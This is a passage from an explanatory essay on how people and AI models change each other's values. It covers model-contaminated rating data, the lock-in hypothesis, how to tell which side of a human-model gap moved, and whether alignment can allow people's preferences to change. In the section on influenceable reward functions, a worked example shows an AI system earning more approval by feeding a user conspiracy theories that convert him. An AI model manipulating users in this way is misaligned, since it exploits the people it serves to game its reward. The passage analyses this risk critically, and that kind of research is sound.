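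Ratings may also do little to change a model's values. *Value Drifts* (2025) reports that in two standard collections of ranked answers, the preferred and rejected answers usually took almost the same stance, so the rankings provide little information about which stance the model should take.

Personalisation moves an assistant toward one user instead of the average rater, usually through the saved notes described earlier. Retraining on recent text brings in new words, events and attitudes.

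### Ratings and text that models have already influenced

Each of these sources may carry the influence of earlier models. A rater, for example, can ask a chatbot which of two answers is better. Employers often catch careless raters by including questions with known answers, but a question about preference has no known correct answer. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) proposes a way to detect raters who rely on chatbots without using known answers. It tests the method on simulated crowds built from real datasets, including one in which people compared answers from two models. Simulated crowds can't show how many real raters use chatbots this way.

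Some researchers openly use AI judges. Language models including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 labeled many of the comparisons in the preference data for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), following nearly the same guideline as the human annotators. A model trained on such labels moves partly toward other models' predictions of what people prefer.

Even raters who work alone may have read thousands of chatbot answers and come to expect a certain length or layout. An assistant's notes about its user may also reflect the assistant's influence, because they record what she says after she has started using it.

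Text is no safer, as Pew's estimates of AI writing on the web suggest. Suppose that people say "cup" 40 per cent of the time and models say it 60 per cent of the time, and that models write a third of all new text. The rate in new text will then be

⅔ × 40 + ⅓ × 60 ≈ 47 per cent.

A developer who took this text as a record of human usage would conclude that people had moved 7 points toward the models, even though nobody had changed. A new model trained to match the text would also end up 7 points short of actual human usage.

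### The lock-in hypothesis

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when models learn from people who are learning from models. In its mathematical model, one AI and *n* users try to estimate the same unknown quantity. Each user keeps collecting her own evidence and tells the AI what she believes and how sure she is. The AI pools everyone's beliefs, and each user combines the result with her own evidence. Her one mistake is to treat the AI's belief as independent evidence when it is partly based on her own.

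Let *s* be the weight that each user gives to the AI's confidence, and *r* the weight that the AI gives to each user's. If the AI becomes one unit more confident, each user becomes *s* units more confident. When all *n* users report back, the AI adds

*n* × *r* × *s*

units to its own confidence, although nobody has learned anything new. If this product is less than 1, the echo dies away and everyone eventually arrives at the true value. If it is more than 1, the echo grows each time round, while real evidence accumulates only at a steady rate. Early errors then outweigh everything that users learn later, and the whole group becomes certain of a false answer.

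With 100 users and both weights at 0.08, the product of the three numbers is 0.64, and an echo shrinks to about a hundredth of its original size after ten rounds. Raising both weights to 0.12 increases the product to 1.44, and the echo grows to 38 times its original size in the same time.

Qiu and colleagues call the condition for lock-in relatively weak, but it is weak only if the weight the AI gives each user doesn't fall as the number of users grows. If the AI averaged its users' beliefs, *r* would be 1/*n* and the condition would become *s* > 1, so users would have to trust the AI's belief more than their own. Qiu and colleagues concede that lock-in isn't automatic in very large groups, since people tend to give each member of a larger group less weight. Their model also leaves out conversation between users, fact-checking, and any knowledge the AI gains independently of people.

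Users and the AI come to agree whether the group locks in on an error or reaches the truth, so close agreement doesn't show which has happened. The AI starts with no opinion of its own, so a group that locks in has converged on an exaggerated version of its own early mistakes.

The researchers also ran a simulation in which 100 copies of GPT-4.1 Nano played people with opinions taken from a Reddit forum. The copies repeatedly consulted another copy, which posed as an expert but only summarised the group's views. On all four topics, opinions clustered near one end of the scale. But copies of one model share its leanings, so the opinions may have clustered for reasons that wouldn't affect a varied group of people.

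Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, the collection of ChatGPT conversations used in some of the accommodation studies. They extracted the concepts that users mentioned, kept those related to morality, politics or religion, and measured their variety by how closely related they were. If each new version of GPT absorbed its users' ideas and fed them back, this variety should have started to fall faster, or rise more slowly, when a new version arrived. On the main measure, this happened after all three version changes they could study.

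Other results were mixed. Over the whole period, variety fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5. The researchers also followed the most active 1 per cent of users, allowing for differences between them. Version changes were associated with lower variety on all six measures, but the association was statistically significant for only two, neither of them the main measure.

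Qiu and colleagues aren't certain why variety fell and call their evidence preliminary. People may have brought different tasks to each new version. They also assume that each version had learned from recent users. Their main analysis compares users only with one another, so it can't show whether users were moving toward GPT or just becoming more alike.

### Splitting up a gap

To see how much each side has moved, researchers need to measure both at least twice. For example, a survey could ask people and a model how acceptable it is to tell a white lie, and score the answers from 0 (never) to 100 (always).

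| | People | Model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First survey | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| Later survey | 52 | 55 | 3 |

The gap has shrunk by 17 points, or 85 per cent. People moved 12 of those points and the model moved 5, so people account for 12/17 of the reduction, or about 71 per cent. This makes the reduction less of a success for the developer than it looks.

The developer could also compare both versions of the model with a frozen reference, a record of human judgement that stays the same. The obvious choice here is the first survey, in which people scored 40. The old version was 20 points away from that figure and the new one is 15 points away, an improvement of 25 per cent instead of 85.

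AI may have caused only part of people's 12-point shift. Suppose people who hardly use AI also started at 40 and have moved to 44. Whatever moved them would probably have moved AI users by about 4 points too, which leaves about 8 attributable to AI.

| Source of the movement | Points | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| The model changed | 5 | 29% |
| People changed, as those with little exposure to AI also did | 4 | 24% |
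| People changed by more than that | 8 | 47% |

Each subtraction adds uncertainty. The 8-point figure depends on four survey averages, two for each group. If each average has a standard error of 2 points, the result has a standard error of 4, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0 to 16. A survey can therefore measure the gap quite well and still leave great uncertainty about how much of the change was due to AI.

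Percentages can also mislead when one side moves away from the other. If the model had gone from 60 to 65 while people went from 40 to 52, the gap would have closed by 7 points, and people's 12-point move would be 171 per cent of that change. Reporting each side's movement in points is clearer in such cases.

The two movements may also affect each other. A developer whose raters are now at 52 has less reason to lower the model's score than one whose raters are still at 44. People's movement toward the model may therefore have reduced the model's movement toward them.

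The model by Tomašev and colleagues described earlier is an extreme case of this. The long-run gap between the user and the assistant's picture of her, *v*/λ, doesn't depend on α, the strength of the assistant's pull on her. If conditions change by 0.5 points per step (*v*) and the assistant updates at a rate of 0.1 (λ), the gap is 5 points with or without the pull. But if she learns from experience at a rate of 0.05, a pull of 0.1 doubles the distance by which she trails conditions, from 10 points to 20. Someone who measured only the gap between user and assistant could not tell these cases apart.

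### Designs that separate the two movements

Researchers have several ways to find out who moved, and each has a different blind spot.

| Design | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen reference | How far a model has moved toward people as they once were | Good reasons for people to have changed since |
| Little-exposed comparison group | How much people moved beyond the general trend | Indirect influence, and other differences between the groups |
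| Random assignment | Whether using an AI caused people to change | Effects that take years or spread through a population |
| Staggered releases | Whether people change once a model reaches them | Slow effects, and other events at the same time |
| Models held fixed | Whether people's judgements of the same models change | Why people changed, and how newer models respond |

In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed about 1.26 million votes cast on Chatbot Arena between May 2023 and August 2024. On this website, people put a question to two anonymous models and then vote for the better answer, a tie, or "both are bad". Many of the models stayed on the site unchanged for months, and the researchers held the models fixed by using only votes on pairs of these.

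For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, where the average share was 17.1 per cent. It rose in all 14 pairs that had many votes in both years, from 15.5 to 23.3 per cent overall. In 2024 the stronger model in a pair kept winning about the same share of the decisive votes, so voters hadn't changed their minds about which models were better. Individual voters grew harsher over time, and people who joined later were harsher from their first recorded vote.

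Across the site, the share of "both are bad" votes hardly changed, from 19.4 per cent in May 2023 to 20.6 per cent in August 2024. But the researchers estimated that a typical model from the end of the period would score about 78 per cent against one from the beginning. The models had improved, and the judges had become stricter by enough to roughly cancel the effect on the share. Because the judges had become stricter with nearly all models, Chen and colleagues could estimate the drift for each model from votes on the others. Correcting for this drift reduced the average monthly rise from 1.40 points to 0.19.

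Chen and colleagues think better models raised people's expectations. The votes fit that explanation but can't confirm it, because every voter was using AI and there was no group with little exposure to AI to compare them with. Voters also wrote their own questions, which may have become harder in ways the records don't capture, although the rise appeared for easy questions too.

Judges can also appear to become more lenient. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025), 63 researchers at Duke University rated AI-generated research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. Without telling the raters, Zhang and colleagues included the same human-written idea in both rounds. They used the first ratings to adjust how their system selected ideas for the second. The new ideas seemed better, but the gain disappeared once the analysis accounted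 for changes in how people rated the repeated idea.

Ratings of that idea rose by an average of 0.44 points on a scale from 0 to 10, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.12 to 1.01. The rise could be due to chance, so the study doesn't firmly establish that people became more lenient. It does show that an AI system can appear to improve by an amount no larger than the uncertainty about how much its judges' standards changed.

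Researchers can distinguish noise from real change by measuring people's preferences repeatedly. A model trained on someone's early answers should be about equally inaccurate on all her later ones if her answers only fluctuate, but its errors should grow over time if her preferences are changing. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) applies this test to moral choices and finds that, for some participants, the errors grew in three of four settings.

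To measure the model's movement instead, researchers can keep the judge fixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses the same judge to score a model before and after a change, so the judge's biases largely cancel. With 30 questions on each aspect of alignment, the method can detect a shift as small as 3 percentage points if the model's scores started high, but noisier models have to shift by 6 to 11 points. It missed most of the drift in models that reason before they answer, because a few hundred words of reasoning could hide it. The tests covered only two small models, and the method isn't designed to detect movement in people.

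People with little exposure to AI are a useful comparison group only if AI hasn't influenced them indirectly. In the noisy voter model described earlier, the word a hub used most also spread to speakers with no direct link to it. If the comparison group in the white-lie survey moved 4 points because its members talk to people who use AI, then AI accounts for 12 points instead of 8. People who avoid AI may also differ from others in age, education or outlook. The podcast study had no obvious comparison group because ChatGPT reached everyone at about the same time, so the researchers compared words instead of people.

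Random assignment accounts for differences between groups, and most of the experiments on opinions used it. Qiu and colleagues suggest extending it to everyday chatbot use with a browser extension that alters what a chatbot shows to randomly chosen users. They add that companies with their own chatbots could run larger and longer experiments. Staggered releases would be the next best option. If a model reached one region a year before another, researchers could check whether people in each region changed only after it arrived, though the developer might have had reasons for choosing one region first.

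Measuring people can change them. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people often form a preference while answering a question about it. For example, they favour a medical treatment more when they read how many patients survive than when they read the equivalent number who die. Researchers comparing surveys over time therefore need to keep the wording the same, and it helps to question new people each time.

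### When people change for good reasons

A frozen reference doesn't reflect any later change in people. Suppose people moved from 40 to 52 on white lies because they had heard better arguments, while the model moved from 60 to 52. The two would now agree exactly, but comparing the model with the frozen reference would still show a 12-point gap.

Some changes in people's values would happen without any AI. Kanwal and Tran cite large international surveys showing that values differ between generations, partly according to how secure people were when they were young. A comparison group with little exposure to AI would reveal such a trend. It wouldn't separate good changes caused by AI, such as a student learning to enjoy mathematics from a tutoring program, from changes that people would have objected to beforehand, because both would be attributed to AI.

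### Training on approval when preferences can change

A developer who trains a system on people's approval may unintentionally reward it for changing what those people approve of. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model this problem formally in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They start from the Markov decision process, a standard model of repeated decisions. At each step, the system takes an action, the world moves from one state to another, and a reward function scores the step. Training favours the way of acting that earns the highest total score.

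Carroll and colleagues add the person's cognitive state, which includes anything that affects her judgement, such as her preferences, beliefs and mood. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, and the system's actions can change her cognitive state as well as the world. An action can therefore earn a high reward under her current cognitive state but a low one under the state she will be in next year.

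In one example, a system can either leave a man called Bob alone or show him conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist. If the system later stops showing them, he goes back to his original views.

| Who is judging | Leaving Bob alone | Showing him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is now | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the system's reward at each step is Bob's approval at that moment. Over *n* steps, leaving him alone earns 10*n*. Showing him conspiracy theories earns −100 at the first step and 100 at each later one, for a total of 100*n* − 200. Converting Bob therefore earns more than leaving him alone if there are at least three steps. Over ten steps, it earns 800 instead of 100. If the original Bob could judge all ten steps, he would give them a total of −1,000.

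Anyone who then compared the system's behaviour with Bob's current preferences would find a perfect match, although Bob had done all the moving.

Carroll and colleagues say that recommender systems that learn from clicks over a long period come close to this case. They liken the usual training of language models on human ratings to a different case, in which only the person's final judgement counts, because raters see a whole answer before they judge it. The system then benefits from converting Bob even if there is only one step, since the converted Bob approves of what it has just done.

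The example proves that training can create such an incentive, but not that the incentive is strong in practice, because Carroll and colleagues chose the numbers for illustration. Adding the numbers up also assumes that a point means the same to Bob before and after his conversion, which they acknowledge is disputed. A language model trained on ratings of single answers has little opportunity to change a rater step by step, though it may still learn to flatter or mislead her within one answer.

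Carroll and colleagues compared eight definitions of what an aligned system should maximise. The middle column shows what each would lead the system to do with Bob as he is at the start.

| Whose judgement counts | Effect on Bob | A weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | Converts him | Rewards making people easier to please |
| The person's at the end | Converts him | Ignores all earlier judgements |
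| The person's at the start | Leaves him alone | Can hold people to views they would have outgrown |
| Those the person would have come to hold without the AI | Leaves him alone | Can still push someone into a life he wants now but would hate |
| The person's at each moment, provided the AI doesn't alter how her judgement develops | Leaves him alone | Often permits nothing but inaction |
| The person's at each moment, looking only one step ahead | Leaves him alone | Still favours clickbait |
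| One set of judgements chosen in advance | Depends on the choice | Somebody has to decide which judgements are right |
| All those the person could come to hold, none of which may rate the AI as worse than inaction | Leaves him alone | Often permits nothing but inaction |

They found that every definition either led to undesirable influence in at least one case or was so cautious that the system could hardly do anything useful. They concluded that the problem may have no straightforward solution.

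The numbers in Bob's table also fit Diana, who has an AI personal trainer. She is tired and doesn't want it to nudge her, but once it has nudged her into exercising, she is full of energy and wants it to continue. Many people would approve of what happened to Diana and object to what happened to Bob, but a rule based only on the numbers has to treat the two cases alike.

The same limit applies to the 8 points in the white-lie survey. Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparing how a person's judgements develop with how they would have developed if the system had done nothing. A comparison group of people with little exposure to the system is a practical way to estimate that influence. The comparison can show how much an AI has changed people, but not whether the change was more like Diana's or Bob's.

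### Do evaluations of alignment track people over time?

Few evaluations seem to measure people more than once. Chen and colleagues say that evidence about changes in human judges is scarce, because most data on how people judge AI come from a single point in time, from systems that were also changing, or from people who knew which system they were judging. Zhang and colleagues report that work on AI-generated research ideas treats human ratings as a fixed "gold standard". Carroll and colleagues, and Kanwal and Tran, say that most alignment methods also treat people's preferences as fixed.

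These are researchers' descriptions of their fields, not counts of published evaluations, so some benchmarks of values or developers' safety reports on new models may include repeated human measurements. Chatbot Arena has something similar, but only because it kept old models on the site while people continued to vote.

How a benchmark handles its human answers determines which movement it can detect. Suppose its makers had run the white-lie survey. If they kept the original human answers and tested only the new model, they would report a fall in the gap from 20 points to 15. If they replaced the old answers with new ones, they would report a fall from 20 points to 3. If they published both sets, readers could see that people had moved 12 points. If they had also asked people how much they use AI, readers could begin to work out why.

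## Does it matter for alignment which side moved?

An AI system's values can end up equally close to people's whichever side moves. One hopeful argument suggests that AI systems will do the moving, as children do when they learn to speak:

1. The grammar of a language is too complex for anyone to write down in full.
2. Children still learn it reliably, because they have to coordinate with the people around them.
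3. AI systems also have to coordinate with people, who won't keep using a system that misunderstands them.
4. Human values, like grammar, are too complex to write down in full.
5. So AI systems may learn human values as reliably as children learn grammar.

No well-known work seems to make exactly this argument, but several come close. LaCroix (2022), in *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, cites the writer Brian Christian and treats children as a rough proof of concept for alignment. Parents have always produced new minds they can't fully control, yet people still align their values well enough to cooperate. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes that translation programs improved when they learned from large samples of real language instead of following rules, and suggests that programs might learn values the same way. But learning values takes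 a powerful AI, which ought to have good values already.

*Niceness is unnatural*, an online essay that argues against such hopes, describes an opposing view close to the third step. On that view, a young mind may have only a few ways to grow up successfully among other agents, and most of them may involve being nice. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) lists weaknesses in the argument that advanced AI would be catastrophic. One, as *Cruxes in Katja Grace's Counterarguments* summarises it, is that AI systems have learned what faces look like without ever leaving out the nose, so they may learn human values well enough too.

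### What coordination teaches

Chater and Christiansen's account of C-induction, or learning to do as others do, gives some support to the comparison between values and grammar. They tentatively class moral codes with language, as things children mostly learn from others, but class the basic principles of cooperation, reciprocation and punishment with abilities that depend mainly on innate constraints. If they are right, a child learns the local moral code with part of morality already in place, whereas a language model has to get that part from its training.

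AI systems seem to learn human values better when they see things in human-like ways. In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn and Sucholutsky (2023) trained AI agents to choose among actions described in text, with rewards that reflected people's judgements of those actions. They repeated this for ten aspects of human values, including honesty and fairness. Agents whose judgements of how similar actions are were closer to people's learned more safely and generalised better to new cases. This supports the hopeful argument when a model already resembles people in this respect, and weakens it when the model doesn't.

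A bigger problem is that two parties can understand each other perfectly and want different things. LaCroix compares alignment to hiring someone to act on one's behalf. For example, a car owner wants a mechanic to do only the necessary repairs, but the mechanic may want to sell her as many as possible. They speak the same language, and the mechanic may know exactly what she wants. A learner who reliably speaks as others do has succeeded in learning their grammar, but a system could predict people's judgements well without pursuing what they value. LaCroix argues only that language is necessary for robust alignment, and says it is obviously not sufficient.

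Coordination is easier when both sides want much the same outcome. *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026) describes a study of 3,456 interactions between people in a simplified game in which a pedestrian meets a vehicle. The researchers worked out three principles behind people's behaviour, such as making the outcome predictable, and built them into a language model. When it played with people, the model scored nearly four times as much as a baseline strategy and 43 per cent more than people scored with one another. The AI moved toward people here, but only because the researchers supplied the norms. The study doesn't show that a model would learn such norms just from having to coordinate.

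### One learner and many speakers

Children do nearly all the adapting when they learn a language, even if adults are just as flexible in conversation. Suppose a child who says "cup" talks equally often with each of 99 adults who say "mug". In every conversation, both speakers shift toward each other by the same small fraction of the gap between them. The two shifts cancel out, so the 100 people still say "mug" 99 per cent of the time on average, and everyone eventually converges on that rate. The child moves 99 per cent of the way because all 99 adults influence her, while her influence is divided among them.

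An AI model in the child's place, with 99 users, would also do 99 per cent of the moving if it kept as much from each conversation as its users did. Having many partners would then make it converge on people. But a chat assistant keeps little from one conversation to the next, so its users' influence on it doesn't add up, even though its influence on each of them can.

Adults who pick up a word from a child tend to stop using it after talking with other adults. Users of a popular model may get less of this correction, because the same model is influencing many of the people they talk to.

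The child therefore succeeds by ending up matching her community, close to where the community began. Coordination alone gives a reason to expect only the match. The hopeful argument also needs the match to lie close to the community's starting point, which depends on how much each side keeps and how often developers retrain their models.

### Conventions and values

When a convention is arbitrary, it matters little which one the two sides settle on. Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967. The switch took money and planning, but afterward the new rule kept cars apart just as the old one had. Similarly, if chat assistants led everybody to say "cup", people would understand one another as well as before.

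A change of convention can still have drawbacks. Words often signal where a speaker grew up or what work they do, and they would signal less if everyone took them from the same source. People might also lose some variety of expression, although the podcast study found no sign so far that they were giving up words that ChatGPT rarely uses. And some features of language aren't arbitrary. Chater and Christiansen point out that common words tend to be short, perhaps because this makes communication more efficient. If people moved toward a wordier style, their communication would become less efficient even if everyone made the same change.

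Values are harder than conventions. Lewis's account of convention suggests one way to tell the two apart, since people prefer to follow a convention only if others do too. Someone who says "mug" would happily switch if everyone else said "cup", but someone who refuses to deceive her friends usually wouldn't want to start just because everyone else had. Many moral rules combine the two. For example, showing respect for the dead is a value, but whether mourners wear black or white is a convention.

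If people give up a value of this kind and adopt a model's, the change may be a loss by their old standards and a gain by their new ones. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) uses the term "performative target shift" for cases where an AI system changes the values people use to judge it. One of its examples is that people who deal with AI all the time might gradually become more willing to let it act on its own.

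Suppose that 70 per cent of people object to an assistant sending emails without asking, and that five years later only 30 per cent do. An assistant that had sent emails without asking throughout would now seem much better aligned. Großmann argues that alignment should be assessed against a target set in advance, much as negligence law judges an act by what people could have known at the time. Such a target has the same drawback as a frozen reference, since people may have had good reason to drop their objection.

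### Sour grapes and learning

We can't tell whether the change over emails was a loss without knowing why people stopped objecting. They may have formed what the social theorist Jon Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (1983), called adaptive preferences, which are wants that shrink to fit what people can get, without their choosing or noticing it. The book's title comes from the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that he doesn't want them. Elster used the idea to criticise utilitarian theories that judge a society by how well it satisfies people's wants, since having no unsatisfied wants doesn't show that someone is well off.

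Something similar could happen with AI. Imagine a patient who wants a doctor to explain her test results, but her clinic offers only a chatbot. A year later, she no longer wants to see a doctor and gives the chatbot the highest rating, although it hasn't changed.

However, she may have learned that the chatbot explains things better and never hurries her. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) distinguish several ways preferences change. People adapt to what is available, sometimes under oppressive conditions, as the philosophers Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum have argued. They also learn about the world and themselves, reflect on what they want, and sometimes change their values on purpose, for example by practising an art to appreciate it more.

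Elster suggested that adaptation and learning differ in whether the change reverses. The fox should want the grapes again once he can reach them, whereas someone who has tried both options and learned from them should keep her new preference. The clinic could apply this test by offering the patient a doctor again. In a comparable study that Kanwal and Tran cite, randomly chosen people lost access to Facebook before the 2018 American election. They then followed less news, became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being. A similar trial with chat assistants could show which changes in attitude depend on continued use.

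A reversal wouldn't show that the change had been bad, though. In the earlier example, Bob loses his new views once the conspiracy theories stop, but Diana might also go back to her old habits if her AI trainer stopped nudging her to exercise.

### Tools, human text and second thoughts

People have always changed with their tools, so a defender of AI could ask why AI should be different. Kanwal and Tran collect considerable evidence for the general point. The psychologist James Gibson, for instance, argued that people perceive their surroundings in terms of what they can do with them. A new tool therefore changes what people think they can do, and over time perhaps what they want. Schools and public health campaigns deliberately try to change people's preferences. Kanwal and Tran conclude that such influence is natural and that the task is to govern it.

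This is a good reply to anyone who thinks people always lose something when they adapt to AI. But it doesn't make a match between people and an AI better evidence that the AI has learned anything. Typewriters changed how people wrote without learning what writers wanted. A single digital system can also influence many people at once. In another experiment Kanwal and Tran describe, altering what 689,003 Facebook users saw changed the emotions they expressed.

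Another reply is that training language models mostly on text that people wrote makes the models more like people, as a summary of *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* puts it. Someone who moves toward a model may therefore be moving toward other people, much as she would by reading widely. This is probably true to some extent, but those people may not be a fair sample. The writing assistant in Agarwal and colleagues' study made Indians write more like Americans. A model can also exaggerate what is common, as the network that judged faces did, so people who adopted its opinions could become more uniform than the people who wrote its training text. And even if the model's opinions were representative, a user who adopted them would have moved away from her own, so her agreement with the model wouldn't show that it had learned what she valued.

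A change may also well be an improvement if people approve of it after thinking about it, but they judge it with the values they have acquired, as Bob does when he approves of his conversion afterward. Approval beforehand is better evidence, as when someone takes up painting because she wants to learn to enjoy it. But requiring it would rule out some welcome changes, including Diana's, since she didn't want to be nudged. It would also help to know whether people who heard the same arguments without using the assistant came to the same view.

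### Definitions that allow people to change

Some researchers now count human change as part of alignment. Shen and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Human-AI Interaction Alignment*, describe a "bidirectional" process in which people and AI adapt to each other. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) also predicts that both will adapt, but treats some possible changes in people as a risk. If any mutual adaptation counted as alignment, a group that had given in to its AI assistants would count as a success. Shen and Pataranutaporn also want people to be able to engage critically with AI, which could exclude such cases if researchers found a good way to measure critical engagement.

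Another approach is for the system to aim for what a person would want if she knew more and had thought harder. This accommodates her learning, since the system can treat her better-informed preferences as the target all along. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that this approach doesn't cover what they call genuine value change, where the new values are no better informed than the old ones. It is also unclear how to combine the preferences of a person's past, present and future selves, because somebody has to decide how much each should count.

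Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning AI systems with standards suited to their roles rather than with preferences. For a general-purpose assistant, the standard is the ideal of a good assistant, which would admit uncertainty about what its user wants and leave hard choices to her. It would respect her deeper values even when they conflict with a passing request, and refuse to help her harm others. It would also let her values develop through exploration, reflection, choice or even drift, without manipulating or restricting them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings already works partly like this, because raters usually judge how well an answer meets a standard such as helpfulness, not whether they personally want it.

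This makes room for people to change, but the assistant still has to tell acceptable influence from manipulation, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that the line isn't obvious. They leave it to society to decide what a good assistant is. People's idea of a good assistant may itself change as they use assistants, just as voters on Chatbot Arena became stricter about what counts as a good answer. The question of who moved would then apply to the standard too. Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling propose aligning AI with principles chosen by a fair process. Großmann finds this more plausible than assuming a single correct set of values, but raises a similar objection, that someone then has to define a fair process.

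Kanwal and Tran would have a system improve people's well-being within limits on how it may change them. They propose five constraints.

| Constraint | What it is meant to prevent | A difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Lasting conflict between a person's momentary wants, goals, commitments and values | All of these may shift together |
| Reflective endorsement | Regret, judged by her preferences at the end | The system may have shaped those preferences |
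| Bounded influence | Large or rapid changes, compared with a baseline | Somebody has to choose the baseline |
| Epistemic integrity | Growing factual errors that affect what she wants | Values can change without any factual error |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | Loss of future options while the system is unsure what she wants | The system has to predict how her beliefs and preferences will develop |

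Bounded influence is the constraint closest to the question of who moved. At each time *t*, it measures

Δ(*t*) = distance between her expected preferences with the system and with the baseline.

Each of these distances must stay below one limit, and their sum over the whole period must stay below another. In the white-lie survey described earlier, people who used AI ended up 8 points away from where they would otherwise have been. If that distance had grown by 2 points in each of four surveys, the sum would be 2 + 4 + 6 + 8 = 20. If people then stayed 8 points away for five more surveys, the sum would rise to 60 with no further change in anyone. A lasting change therefore keeps moving the sum closer to its limit, whether the change was good or bad.

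Kanwal and Tran intend the limit on each distance to control how fast people change. As written, however, it limits how far they can be from the baseline at any moment, so even very slow change could eventually exceed it. Because the formula compares expected preferences, it could also miss some influence. A system equally likely to push someone 10 points up or down would leave the average unchanged and register as having no influence.

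The result also depends on the baseline. For a tutoring program, Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing the student with one who had a human tutor, so that a love of mathematics either tutor would have inspired doesn't count as the program's influence. They concede that a baseline of no intervention works badly for someone already on a path of addiction or violence, because that person may need help to change. They say that once preferences can change, alignment is underdetermined until people decide which changes count as improvements.

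The epistemic integrity constraint distinguishes Bob from Diana, which the approval scores could not, because Bob's conversion gave him false beliefs, while Diana could start exercising without being wrong about anything. But the constraint covers only errors of fact, so it would not apply if a user came to care less about privacy after years with an assistant and believed nothing false about what it did with her data.
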